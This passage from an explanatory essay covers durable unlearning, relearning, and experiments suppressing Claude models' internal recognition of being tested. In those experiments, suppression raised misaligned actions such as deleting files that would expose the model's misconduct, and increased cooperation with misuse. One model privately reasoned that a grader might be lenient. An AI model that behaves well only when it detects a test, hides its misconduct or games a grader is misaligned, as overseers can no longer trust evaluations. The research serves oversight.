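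Two models can behave alike and still relearn at different speeds. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training a randomly initialised model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The copy showed the same apparent lack of knowledge but relearned substantially more slowly when trained further. Tests of the two models' outputs before that further training, including ablation experiments, would not have revealed this difference.

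Some unlearning methods hold up better under further training. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a method that left models answering only 3% of the forgotten questions correctly after further training. In a harsher test, accuracy on three of the five forgotten topics reached 15% after 1,000 steps of training on the other two. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) found that recovery depends on both the unlearning objective and the rule for updating the weights. With the best combination, the model stayed close throughout relearning to one that had never seen the forgotten data.

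Relearning is easy to confuse with self-repair because both bring back a behaviour that seemed to be gone. Self-repair uses the model's existing weights and ends when the researcher lifts the ablation. Relearning changes the weights after the measurement, so the measurement cannot include its effects.

In the three-part model from the first section, deleting A abolishes the behaviour because nothing else in the model can do A's job. Further training might still restore the behaviour quickly, since B1 and B2 are intact and training only has to rebuild A. A fast return is therefore not evidence that the model had a backup circuit.

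How much relearning matters in practice depends on who can train the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that reapplying the same unlearning update after fine-tuning recovered some of its effect. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could reapply the update after each fine-tuning run, but not to copies of the weights it had released publicly.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

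Developers have also suppressed internal representations to find out what a model's good behaviour depends on. A model might behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use if it recognises the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report released with Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes an attempt to measure this effect.

Anthropic collected 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to being tested. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, including one for fake or suspicious content. The other four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one. The researchers pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every token, and recorded whether the model mentioned that it might be in a test and whether it took a misaligned action. In one scenario, the misaligned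 action was deleting files that would have exposed the model's misconduct.

| Evaluation | Responses that mention a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, mostly 5% or less |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
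| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the first evaluation, suppressing each of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. Suppressing ten random features by the same amount had a smaller effect and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase in misaligned actions. The random features are a matched control only for the autoencoder features, because Anthropic did not set the four contrast directions to the same strength.

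Anthropic concluded only that the model's avoidance of misaligned behaviour depends partly on its awareness of being evaluated. The company added that even under the most effective suppression, the model misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time on the first evaluation. It also acknowledged that the directions might mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, and that it had tuned the strength of the suppression by hand.

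The increase in misaligned actions is better evidence than the zeros, because it shows that something the researchers suppressed had been holding those actions back. When nothing changes, as on the financial crimes evaluation, the model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test. Alternatively, it may still recognise the test through representations that nobody suppressed, or through later components that make up for the loss. Anthropic took the variation between evaluations as a sign that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned". That reading requires evidence that the suppression removed the model's awareness of being tested, but the researchers could observe only whether the model mentioned it.

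The same difficulty arises with an earlier version of the model, which was more sensitive to the suppression and sometimes took misaligned actions at a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic inferred that later training had improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests. But almost every direction completely stopped the earlier version from mentioning tests, whereas the researchers report only a significant decrease for the final version. The final version may have behaved better partly because it remained more aware that it was being tested.

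The method also differs from ablation because subtracting a fixed amount at every token can overshoot. Where the signal was weak, the subtraction pushes the activation past the opposite end of its normal range, like the more extreme doses in the previous section. To check whether the directions matter without intervention, Anthropic looked at 1,000 unmodified responses from the earlier version. Among those that did not mention a test, four of the features predicted misaligned behaviour slightly better than chance. This makes it more plausible that the features play a role in ordinary runs, although they explained little of the variation.

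Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested suppression on a model whose behaviour in deployment they already knew. They had trained it to add a particular kind of annotation to its Python code more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. When they suppressed its awareness of evaluation, it wrote code in evaluations as it did when deployed. They had derived the steering direction used for suppression from the model before this training, so the direction did not simply encode the annotation habit. Suppression can therefore work for a deliberately trained habit, though a habit that arose during normal training may be harder to isolate. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effects on other models varied by model and task, and that reducing awareness doubled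 how often Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its finding that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other behaviour. Anthropic suggested that the model might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests, or that reasoning about whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting. Mowshowitz also reports that the suppression made the model mention tests less often without much affecting its unexpressed awareness of them. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern of increased cooperation with misuse and limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

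Evidence from 2026 gives further reason not to rely on what a model mentions. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions instead of suppressing them. An early version of the model never mentioned a grader during an expense-auditing task, but the translations included "maybe the grader is lenient".

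The same document includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Claude Opus 5 before its release. In one evaluation, the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of its responses. When asked to compare real deployment data with imitations, it identified the real data 95% of the time. The institute said it could not be confident that good results in its evaluation reflected behaviour in deployment.

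### One claim at three strengths

Suppose a developer finds a circuit in a model that writes insecure code, removes the circuit, and wants to tell others that the problem is solved.

The weakest version of the claim is that *on these test requests, the model without C no longer writes insecure code*. The developer can support it by ablating all of C at once, using the same replacement values as the released model, and checking complete answers for insecure code. Ablating random sets of the same size shows whether general damage could explain the result. The model must also still write working code.

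The number of requests tested limits even this version if the developer means it to apply to requests of that kind in general. A model that fails on 3% of such requests would still handle 100 of them without a failure about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A stronger claim is that *the model without C will rarely write insecure code for its users*. To support it, the test requests have to resemble what users will ask, with varied wording and in both long and short conversations. People who had no part in choosing C should try to bring the behaviour back. If the model can tell the tests from real use, the developer also needs evidence from real use. Searching for components that became more important after the removal is worthwhile here, because a component that restores a little of the behaviour on the test requests could restore more on others. The claim should state how rare "rarely" is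 as a number, since no finite set of tests can support a claim that the model will never write insecure code.

The strongest version of the claim is that *with further training, the model will not start writing insecure code again any sooner than a model that had never written any*. An ablation that someone can switch off does not support this, so the developer has to delete C from the weights. The developer then has to train copies of the edited model, and of a comparison model that never learned the behaviour, on several kinds of data, including harmless data. If the two take equally long to start writing insecure code, the deletion has worked as well as never teaching the behaviour, at least for the kinds and amounts of training tested. Anyone who can train the model could still teach it to write insecure code.
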